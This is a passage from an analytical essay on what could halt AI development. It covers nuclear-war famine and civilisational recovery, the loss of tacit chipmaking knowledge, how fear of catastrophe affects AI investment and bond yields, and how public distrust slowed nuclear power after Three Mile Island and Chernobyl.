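| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, crop production fell by 7% over the first five years. In the largest, it was down by about 90% after three or four years, and Australia and New Zealand fared best. Even then, roughly a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied survived.

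The first step, estimating the amount of soot, is the least certain. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate for long. Other climate scientists, including some of Xia's co-authors, dispute the simulation's assumptions about how much fuel would burn. The assumptions about food in Xia's study are also pessimistic in some ways, since countries might keep trading or switch to hardier crops.

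Whether AI development resumes would depend on where the survivors are as well as how many there are. The countries that are safest in the model make no advanced chips. Taiwan does, but it grows only about a third of the calories its people eat, so a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause food shortages that close its chip factories, even if no bomb fell within 3,000 kilometres of them.

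Human extinction would take a much worse disaster. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez thinks a collapse would be very unlikely to kill off the survivors within a generation, even if the catastrophe killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter. She considers extinction fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

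Her main argument is that survivors would be spread across many groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is about 45%, but she finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

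The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between them would raise the risk, and a nuclear winter would hit many groups at once. Some of her research was also limited. She spent five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years without modern food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. Still, people lived without these systems for most of human history, which is good evidence that some could do so again.

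### Would the survivors rebuild industry?

William MacAskill, another philosopher, is optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his examples is Hiroshima, where power returned to some areas within a day of the atomic bombing and the population recovered within about a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help. His comparison with early farmers is more persuasive. Early farmers spent thousands of years breeding wild grasses into productive crops, and survivors would start with those crops.

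Rodriguez tried to quantify recovery in a companion draft written in 2019 and 2020. She considered a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows it, because people in several regions invented it separately after the last ice age. But the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one, while others think Britain's depended on a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention.

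Rodriguez had only one case to go on, so she had to guess how long a farming society would normally take to industrialise. Her best guess was 10,000 years. Her pessimistic figure was 90,000, which assumes that only one history in ten would have produced an industrial revolution as early as ours did. She estimated that the books, tools and skills left over from our civilisation would speed up recovery by a factor of between 3 and 90. Her resulting ranges are 100 to 3,700 years for the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic figure, slightly wider than the ranges of roughly 110 to 3,300 and 1,000 to 30,000 years that dividing by those factors gives.

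Her estimates of the chance of recovery, between 97% and 99.99%, come from a separate step. She put the annual chance of a natural disaster wiping out humanity at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. That risk adds up to about 0.01% over 100 years and about 4% over 33,000 years, and she treats the remaining probability as the chance of recovery. But this is only the chance that no natural disaster wipes out humanity first. Her estimate assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialise, and it leaves out the risk of a second nuclear war.

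Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. She published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

Depleted resources are another reason for doubt. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and miners have since removed much of the easiest coal around the world. MacAskill worries that burning the rest would make it harder to recover from a later collapse. Rodriguez thinks there is enough left for at least one recovery. North Antelope Rochelle, an open-pit mine in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could dig there without advanced machinery, though they would have to live nearby or find a way to move the coal. They could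 also make charcoal from wood. But Rodriguez doubts that resources would last through many collapses.

Rodriguez's and MacAskill's views that industry would recover should not count as independent, because MacAskill advised Rodriguez's project. She also drew heavily on the work of Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in the essay collection *How Worlds Collapse*. A small group of people has produced most of the thinking on this question. I think some kind of industry would probably recover, but nobody has the evidence to justify a probability of 99.99%.

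### From basic industry to advanced chips

Rodriguez's estimates are about regaining today's level of technology in general, and her evidence is strongest for simple technology such as soap, kilns, windmills and radios. Making advanced chips requires far more people and far more specialised work.

Suppose 800,000 people survive and farm as efficiently as Britain did after its eighteenth-century agricultural revolution. By Rodriguez's account, each farm worker could then support five other people, so about 130,000 people would have to farm. If half of the others were children, old people or their carers, about 330,000 workers would remain for all other jobs. TSMC employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024, and ASML, which makes its lithography machines, employed more than 40,000. Staffing those two companies at the same level would require more than a third of the remaining workers,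 and the rest would have to cover ASML's thousands of suppliers as well as copper mining, teaching and all other work.

A larger surviving population would have a better chance of resuming AI development. The United States had about 175 million people when one of its engineers built the first integrated circuit in 1958, so a surviving population of that size might be able to make simple chips on its own. But no country today makes the most advanced chips alone. To make those, survivors would need long-distance trade in machines and materials, which would require ships, fuel and enough peace for people to rely on contracts.

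Electricity would be easier to obtain than chips, though windmills would not supply enough. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 5.7 kilowatts on average. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips that can draw 700 watts each, or 11.5 megawatts in all. Powering them would take about 2,000 such windmills, not counting cooling. A single large hydroelectric dam could supply that many times over, if it was still standing and someone knew how to run it.

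### Could people forget how to build AI?

Skills can disappear even when examples of the work survive. Rodriguez notes that people on one of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and were stranded there for generations. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years without knowing how to make the material. She thinks books would prevent most such losses today. About 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts.

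The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, give a reason to doubt that books are enough to recover a lost technology. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. If making nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge, and nobody designs any for two generations or so, that tacit knowledge will be lost when the last designers die. Later engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it.

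One line of evidence is that the original American bomb project grew far larger than planned. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a later version of the study, the physicist John Manley planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 with room for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. The physics was already well understood in 1942, and some physicists thought that building the bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. Most of the unexpected work was in engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

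MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up. Interviewees' estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from only about fifty to seventy.

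Other countries' attempts to build the bomb are the best test, because some of them had excellent instructions. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full backing, but Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it had neither a bomb nor a finished design, partly because it lacked skilled people.

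MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several of the argument's weaknesses. Designers who wanted to keep testing weapons had a motive to say that written knowledge was not enough. The Soviet Union and Iraq also had to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, so the time they took is weak evidence of how long design alone takes. And the Soviet team succeeded at its first test. It knew that a bomb was possible and which designs worked, so it didn't have to explore as many alternatives as the Americans had. The evidence therefore supports a slow return much better than a permanent loss.

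A collapse would also be harsher than the disarmament MacKenzie and Spinardi considered. They expected textbooks to survive and civilian nuclear engineers to maintain related skills, but they explicitly excepted social catastrophe. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons programme as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that a government would have to take apart. A collapse could break up the corresponding network for AI all at once.

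No comparable study exists for AI, so whether the same holds there is a matter of judgement. Chipmaking seems to depend on tacit knowledge at least as much as bomb-making does. Under Intel's long-standing Copy Exactly policy, a new factory reproduces every detail of an existing one that might affect the chips, because engineers can't be sure which details matter. When TSMC's Arizona factory fell behind schedule in 2023, the company blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Survivors with only the manuals would struggle to start a factory, since even in a rich country at peace it took experienced staff from abroad.

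Training AI models seems easier to relearn. The methods are mostly code, which anyone can copy exactly. Laboratories in several countries trained models of about GPT-3's size within two years of its release. Some of the practical knowledge is also written down. When Meta released OPT-175B in 2022, it published the engineers' logbook, which records crashes, restarts and attempts to stop the training from going wrong. Frontier laboratories now keep more of their methods secret, so their most recent know-how would be the easiest to lose.

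### What surviving chips, models and papers would save

Existing chips would help only for a few decades. If 10% fail each year, the pessimistic case in the previous section, about 42,000 of a million working chips would be left after 30 years and 27 after a century. Chips in dry storage might last longer, and engineers could repair some of the broken ones. Even so, a society that took 200 years to recover would have to make new ones.

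Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are easy to store but hard to use. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one ordinary hard drive. That drive would probably fail within a decade or two, so someone would have to keep making new copies. Running the model at full precision would take at least 11 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. While the chips lasted, people could use the model to learn chemistry, farming or engineering, which would be especially valuable to a small group with no experts. After that, the weights would be useless until people could build computers again.

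Papers and code would last longest. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a 21-terabyte snapshot of its public code on film in a disused mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. The film is supposed to last for 1,000 years. Public code then included PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main tools for training AI models.

These records would make much of the search for the right methods unnecessary. People spent decades on approaches to AI that failed, but their successors would know from the start that large neural networks work, so they would not have to wait for a new idea once they had the computing power. The first time, 73 years passed between the invention of the transistor in 1947 and GPT-3. But much of that time went into making chips smaller and cheaper, which a paper on neural networks would not speed up.

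### Delay or permanent end?

The length of the halt would depend heavily on whether rebuilding began while experienced engineers were still alive. Someone who was 30 at the time of the collapse could train apprentices for perhaps 40 years. Rodriguez expects that a few regions would keep their farms, power and schools even if a pandemic killed half of humanity. Such regions could pass on the engineers' skills and might restart AI development within decades. I suspect this would also be possible after some nuclear wars, though famine in East Asia, Europe and North America would make it much harder.

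If nobody made chips for two generations, people would have to reinvent the craft from documents and broken machines. The delay would probably be a century or more even if basic industry had survived, and several centuries or millennia if it had not. MacKenzie and Spinardi's history supports the claim that reinvention would be slow, but the figures in years, including Rodriguez's, are guesses.

AI development would eventually resume unless humanity died out, never rebuilt advanced industry, or kept choosing not to build AI. A collapse looks unlikely to cause extinction directly. Never rebuilding advanced industry is harder to rule out, because there is only one example of an industrial revolution and none of a recovery from a worldwide collapse.

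## Does the fear of catastrophe reduce investment before anything happens?

Fear of a catastrophe can reduce investment years before one happens, or even if none ever does. Companies pay for data centres and chip factories now and earn the money back later, so they have reason to worry about a war or collapse before then. The theory is fairly clear, but the evidence that investors behave this way is patchy. In AI, fear of falling behind a rival seems to have affected spending more than fear of catastrophe has so far.

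### How a risk of total loss lowers an asset's value

Investors discount future income. At a discount rate of 8%, they treat $108 due in a year as worth $100 today. If there is also a 2% chance each year that a catastrophe destroys an asset and all its future income, investors will receive on average only 98% of the first year's income, 98% of 98% of the second year's, and so on. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 10.2%, because 1.08/0.98 = 1.102.

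Rounding that to 10%, the table shows what the fear would do to an asset that earns $100 million a year.

| How long the income lasts | Value at 8% | Value at 10% | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $399 million | $379 million | 5% |
| 20 years | $982 million | $851 million | 13% |
| 40 years | $1,192 million | $978 million | 18% |
| Forever | $1,250 million | $1,000 million | 20% |

Long-lived assets lose more value because more of their income comes in later years, by which time a catastrophe is more likely to have happened. AI servers are close to the five-year case, while data-centre buildings and power stations are closer to the 40-year one. With Alphabet's mix of equipment and buildings, a 2% yearly risk would reduce the value of what it buys by perhaps 8% to 10%.

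Whether fear of a catastrophe stops a project depends on the project's profit margin and how long it will earn income. Suppose an asset costs 90% of what it is worth at a discount rate of 8%. If it earns income forever, a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 0.8% is enough to wipe out the profit. If it lasts five years, the risk has to reach about 3.7%. A moderate fear of war might therefore stop a company from building a new power station but not from filling an existing data centre with chips.

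This reasoning works best for disasters that would destroy AI assets and spare others. A fund manager who fears a war over Taiwan can sell shares in chipmakers and buy shares in American railways. A manager who fears human extinction gains nothing by switching, because no asset would be worth anything afterwards. The only useful response is to save less and spend more now. Fear of extinction would therefore reduce AI investment mainly by reducing total savings, which also fund every other borrower.

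### When it pays to wait

Uncertainty gives investors a separate reason to hold back on spending they can't undo. The owner of a data centre, for example, can move or resell the chips but not the foundations.

Suppose a company can build a data centre for $1 billion during a crisis that has a 20% chance of becoming a war within a year. The data centre will be worth $1.3 billion if the crisis passes and nothing if war comes. Building now gives an expected profit of $40 million (0.8 × $1.3 billion − $1 billion).

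The company could also wait a year and build only if peace holds. Say the delay would cut the value of the data centre to $1.2 billion. The expected profit is then 0.8 × $200 million, or $160 million, which is worth $148 million today, discounted at 8%. So the company should wait, even though building at once would be profitable on average.

Waiting helps only if the company will learn something by doing so. If the risk of war is 2% both this year and next, the company learns nothing by waiting a year. Waiting must also cost little. In the example, building at once is better if a year's delay would reduce the data centre's value to less than about $1.05 billion, which could easily happen if a competitor took the customers.

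*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009), by the economist Nicholas Bloom, models how firms respond to a jump in uncertainty. In the model, which Bloom fitted to data on American firms, they pause investment and hiring, and output falls for about six months before rebounding. This suggests that waiting alone would be more likely to slow AI development than to halt it. Firms could keep waiting for years only if the crisis lasted that long.

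### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

The Cold War is the best historical test of how people behave when they expect a catastrophe. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year. If these respondents had expected to lose everything in such a war and had acted on that belief, they would have had very little reason to save for retirement.

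In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for explaining American saving. One measure he used in this line of research was the "doomsday clock", on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to disaster. He found that Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. He later compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that those with more fear of nuclear war tended to save less.

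These studies can't separate the effect of fear from that of everything else that changed over time or differed between countries. The Doomsday Clock moved only a few times a decade, and its setting reflects the opinion of a small committee. Americans' personal saving rate also fell by about half during the 1990s, although their fear of nuclear war faded after 1989 and the theory predicts that saving would then rise. Rising share prices probably caused part of the fall by making people feel richer.

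Asking the same people about both fear and saving avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be savers, even after the researchers controlled for demographic, economic and psychological differences. But there were only 431 respondents, and an unmeasured trait, such as general pessimism, could have caused both the fear and the lack of saving.

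Studies of personal life expectancy give more convincing evidence of cause and effect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several of them. It also describes Russett and Slemrod's result, but reverses its direction. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy reached their area and raised their life expectancy. In another study there, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

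So people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who expects only their own death may still save for their children, which would be pointless if everyone were about to die. These studies also all concern households, whereas large companies make most of the decisions about AI investment.

### Disasters that leave something behind

Most wars and depressions destroy only part of an economy, and investors respond to them differently than to the prospect of total destruction. If investors expect shares to crash while governments keep paying their debts, they will want more government bonds, accept a lower return on them, and demand a higher return on shares.

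The economist Robert Barro used this idea to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, he estimated the risk of disaster from the two world wars, the Great Depression and smaller crises. Across 35 countries he counted 60 falls in output per person of at least 15% over the century, or about a 1.7% chance per country each year. At that risk, his model could produce both a low return on bonds and a large gap between the returns on bonds and shares. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, got a similar result for the gap using longer records of consumption in 28 countries and output in 40.

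The main weakness is that nobody can observe how likely investors think a disaster is. Economists often infer this likelihood from share prices and then use it to explain those same prices. A model that fits the prices well may still be wrong about what investors feared.

In *Disaster Risk and Business Cycles* (2012), François Gourio extended Barro's explanation from prices to investment. In his model, an increase in the probability of disaster causes a recession even if no disaster follows, because firms invest less and hire fewer people. The result depends on how readily people shift their spending between years. If they are reluctant, fear can make them save more as a precaution, and investment may rise.

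*Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, provides some direct evidence, using an index of geopolitical risk built from newspaper articles. Investment tended to fall after the index rose, and it fell more in industries more exposed to the risk. Both threats and actual attacks had an effect. Newspapers may write more about war when something else, such as an oil shortage, is already hurting investment. But the difference between industries makes this less likely to explain the whole result.

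### What interest rates suggest about fear of AI

AI could itself be the catastrophe that investors fear. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out their argument in a January 2023 forum post, which proposed using interest rates to find out whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so in both cases borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation).

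A simple formula for the real interest rate, r, is r = ρ + g/σ. In this formula, ρ measures impatience and includes any risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stayed at 1%, an added extinction risk of 2% a year would raise the rate from 2% to about 4%.

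Long-term real interest rates were low in early 2023, so either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or markets were badly wrong. But smaller fears could go unnoticed in interest rates. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Spread evenly over 30 years, that risk would be about 0.35% a year, and interest rates often move by that much for unrelated reasons.

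Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth, using professional forecasts from as many as 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth. But expected growth explained only 21% to 27% of the variation in the returns on inflation-linked bonds, and about 1% in a larger sample of ordinary bonds. They had not finished their test of causation in the 2023 draft. Their evidence about extinction came mostly from the studies of nuclear fear and personal life expectancy, which don't measure interest rates.

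Uncertainty about future growth also lowers interest rates, because people save more in case growth is poor. In a fuller version of the formula, with the same values for ρ and σ, expected growth of 3% would give a rate of 4%. If growth also had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate would fall to 2%, so rates could be low even when people had both high hopes and serious worries. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that the type of growth matters, because people might still want to save for attractive new products if AI led to them.

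Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest looking at asset prices too. If investors expected AI to be disastrous, they argue, interest rates would be high and asset prices low, and people might bid up the price of things they could enjoy before the disaster. If investors expected AI to go well, shares in companies that own it should be expensive. Looking at asset prices would therefore help to distinguish fear from hope. But Chow and colleagues think share prices are hard to interpret, because higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future profits, a government might seize a successful AI company, and the most successful company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

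*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

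A growing fear of extinction should have pushed bond yields up. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the fall in yields after an average release would mean that investors had lowered either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also list other explanations. For example, AI might enrich wealthy people who buy a lot of bonds, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

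The result also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended a 2025 version of the study by adding more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, leaving almost no effect overall. It is hard to see why investors would fear extinction from one kind and not the other when the technology is so similar. Bond markets therefore show little sign that fear of AI is discouraging saving, though a modest fear could easily have no visible effect on yields.

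### How insurers, lenders and shareholders treat AI

Fear of catastrophe can greatly reduce building when insurers won't cover the risk. Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war, so the owner of a data centre in the Gulf or a chip factory in Taiwan must buy separate cover, get help from a government or bear the loss. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and the Real Estate Roundtable, an American trade group, counted more than $15 billion of property projects that had stalled or been cancelled. The group was lobbying for government support, so its count may be too high. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism.

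Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. But these exclusions apply to things like bad advice from a chatbot, and they mainly affect companies that use or sell AI. They are weak evidence of whether insurers expect a war or a collapse.

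Lenders seem more worried about ordinary business failure than about catastrophe. When Meta raised money with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025 for a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana, it committed to an initial lease of only four years but guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. Investors evidently wanted protection in case Meta left and the buildings were worth less than they had cost.

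The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached about 1.3% of the debt a year in early December 2025, the highest since 2009. If creditors would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a default risk of roughly 2% a year, about the same as the catastrophe risk in the worked example. The real risk was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want a profit. More importantly, Oracle's heavy borrowing to build data centres is a simpler explanation for the high price than fear of a catastrophe.

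Companies' own warnings are weaker evidence. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to their reputation. Lawyers write these disclosures partly to protect companies from lawsuits, and a company can list a risk without changing its plans.

Share prices react to geopolitical news. One study that Chow and colleagues cite found that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, shares in American companies fell further if their headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Another concluded that investors still saw only a very small risk of nuclear war. In July 2024, TSMC's American-listed shares fell 8% in a day after Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence. News of possible new limits on chip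 exports also contributed to the fall.

Fear of war has also helped drive away at least one famous investor. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, bought more than $4 billion of TSMC shares in 2022 and sold them all within months. Buffett said geopolitical tension had been a consideration. TSMC still kept building, and its capital budget for 2026 is about twice the roughly $30 billion it spent in 2024.

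The big AI companies kept investing during the tariff crisis of April 2025. The S&P 500 fell 12% in four trading days, and policy was changing almost daily, so companies had good reason to wait. Alphabet kept its spending plan for the year at about $75 billion, and Meta raised its plan from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. In 2026 AI spending doubled despite the Gulf war. Fear may have reduced each of these totals, but not by enough to stop the growth.

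### Fear of a rival's AI

Some fears make people spend more. The Cold War may have discouraged American households from saving, but it also led the government to spend heavily on research after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. By 1964 federal spending on research and development was nearly 2% of national output.

AI executives describe their own decisions in similar terms. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk than overinvesting. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars but that being too slow to build superintelligence would be worse. The companies' actions are better evidence than these statements, which also help to justify huge spending to shareholders.

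In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. They had probably settled most of those plans already, but they did not postpone them when a strong competitor appeared.

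Rivalry can also keep companies and governments investing in AI even when they all fear catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner calculate that someone choosing on behalf of all humanity might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction could not be reduced to zero. No company or government makes that choice for everyone, and one that holds back gives up the profits and influence while still facing most of the danger from a competitor's system.

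The evidence suggests that rivalry has so far raised investment in AI more than fear of catastrophe has reduced it. It doesn't show how much of the spending was due to rivalry, because demand for AI and hopes of profit were growing too. A war scare over Taiwan would test AI investors more than anything they have faced, since it could threaten most of the supply of chips at once.

Fear of catastrophe would probably deter lenders first. A company that wins the AI race might earn enormous profits, which can justify a dangerous investment, but a lender gets back only its money and the agreed interest, and it could lose nearly as much in a catastrophe. Lenders' fears matter more now that the largest spenders no longer cover their capital expenditure with cash from their operations. Reduced lending would most affect power stations and data-centre buildings that take decades to pay for themselves.

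## Has public distrust stopped a technology before?

Public distrust has helped to stop nuclear power and genetically modified crops in some countries for decades, but it has not ended the development of either one worldwide. Unlike the nervous lenders in the previous section, most of the people who objected had no money in these technologies to withdraw, and worked instead through courts, councils, parliaments and supermarkets. The public had little to do with the "AI winters," when funding for AI research fell sharply, although those periods look like a closer precedent for a halt.

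### American reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities' orders for nuclear reactors had collapsed well before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, according to official statistics in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The accident therefore did not start the collapse, although utilities ordered no reactors for about thirty years after it.

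| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 88 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1986 | 0 | 64 | 101 |
| 1987–2003 | 0 | 7 | 104 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between the early 1970s and the four years before the accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Majority opposition cannot explain this drop, because just before the accident 53% of Americans still supported building more plants and 29% opposed it, according to a poll in The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*.

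Weak demand explains part of it. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but after the 1973 oil shock it grew less than half as fast, and utilities had ordered far more power stations than they needed.

Rising costs also discouraged orders. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after the accident, reported that the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly through inflation and partly through tighter regulation. The average construction time had grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Delay itself adds interest costs. A utility that borrows at 10% and spends $1 billion in equal yearly instalments owes about $1.36 billion at the end if construction takes seven years, but $1.78 billion if it takes twelve.

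Distrust may have caused some of these extra costs. Time blamed the longer construction times on safety and environmental concerns. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the government to review each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly, which delayed licences across the country. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because those states may differ in other ways that affect nuclear costs, but it fits the idea that a determined minority can make a technology more expensive before most people turn against it.

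High costs can then become self-perpetuating. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that reactors, like most technologies, at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970 they became more expensive in the United States and, more gradually, in France. He blames regulation and public opposition, which left engineers with fewer plants to learn from, so later plants stayed expensive. Weak demand would also have reduced this learning, and we cannot tell from the history of orders alone how much each contributed.

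After Three Mile Island, a majority of Americans opposed new nuclear plants for the first time. By the mid-1980s, about 60% opposed building more, yet 54% wanted to keep using nuclear energy, The Wilson Quarterly reported. Later events matched both opinions. Utilities finished many of the plants they had already started, ran them for more hours of the year, and nearly tripled nuclear output between 1978 and 2003. The equivalent for AI would be a halt to development while existing models remained in heavy use.

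### What Chernobyl changed

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was a much worse accident. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, estimates the accident's effect on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. It compares how fast each country's number of operating reactors grew before and after. In the 15 democracies, growth fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year, depending on what else the paper controlled for. In the other 19 countries, it fell by at most 0.3, and in the simplest version of the analysis it did not fall at all.

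The main problem with this estimate is that reactors take years to build. A reactor that started up in 1987 was the result of a decision made in the 1970s, so the number of operating reactors is a poor measure of how investors reacted to an accident in 1986. In the United States the number rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to a peak of 112 in 1990, then levelled off because utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. Chernobyl may have helped prevent a recovery in American orders, but it did not cause the original collapse. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as just one factor in the industry's troubles.

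Makarin and colleagues' evidence about politics is more convincing. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. After the accident they were less likely to, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but did not speak more about other safety issues. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. Donors may have chosen politicians who were already changing their minds, so these comparisons do not prove that money changed votes. Still, they suggest that distrust does more damage to a technology when it has rich competitors who can exploit that distrust.

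Italy is a clearer case of the public stopping nuclear power. Italians voted against it in referendums in November 1987, and by 1990 the country had closed all its reactors. According to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan have since given up nuclear power too. Distrust was not always the reason. Lithuania, for example, agreed to close its Soviet-built reactors to join the European Union. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025, making its chip factories more dependent on imported gas.

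Being close to Chernobyl did not make countries more likely to give up nuclear power. The Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre on Russia and its neighbours, notes that nearby countries seem less affected by the memory of the disaster than many farther away. Ukraine banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later, when it was desperately short of energy. Nuclear plants later supplied more than half of its electricity.

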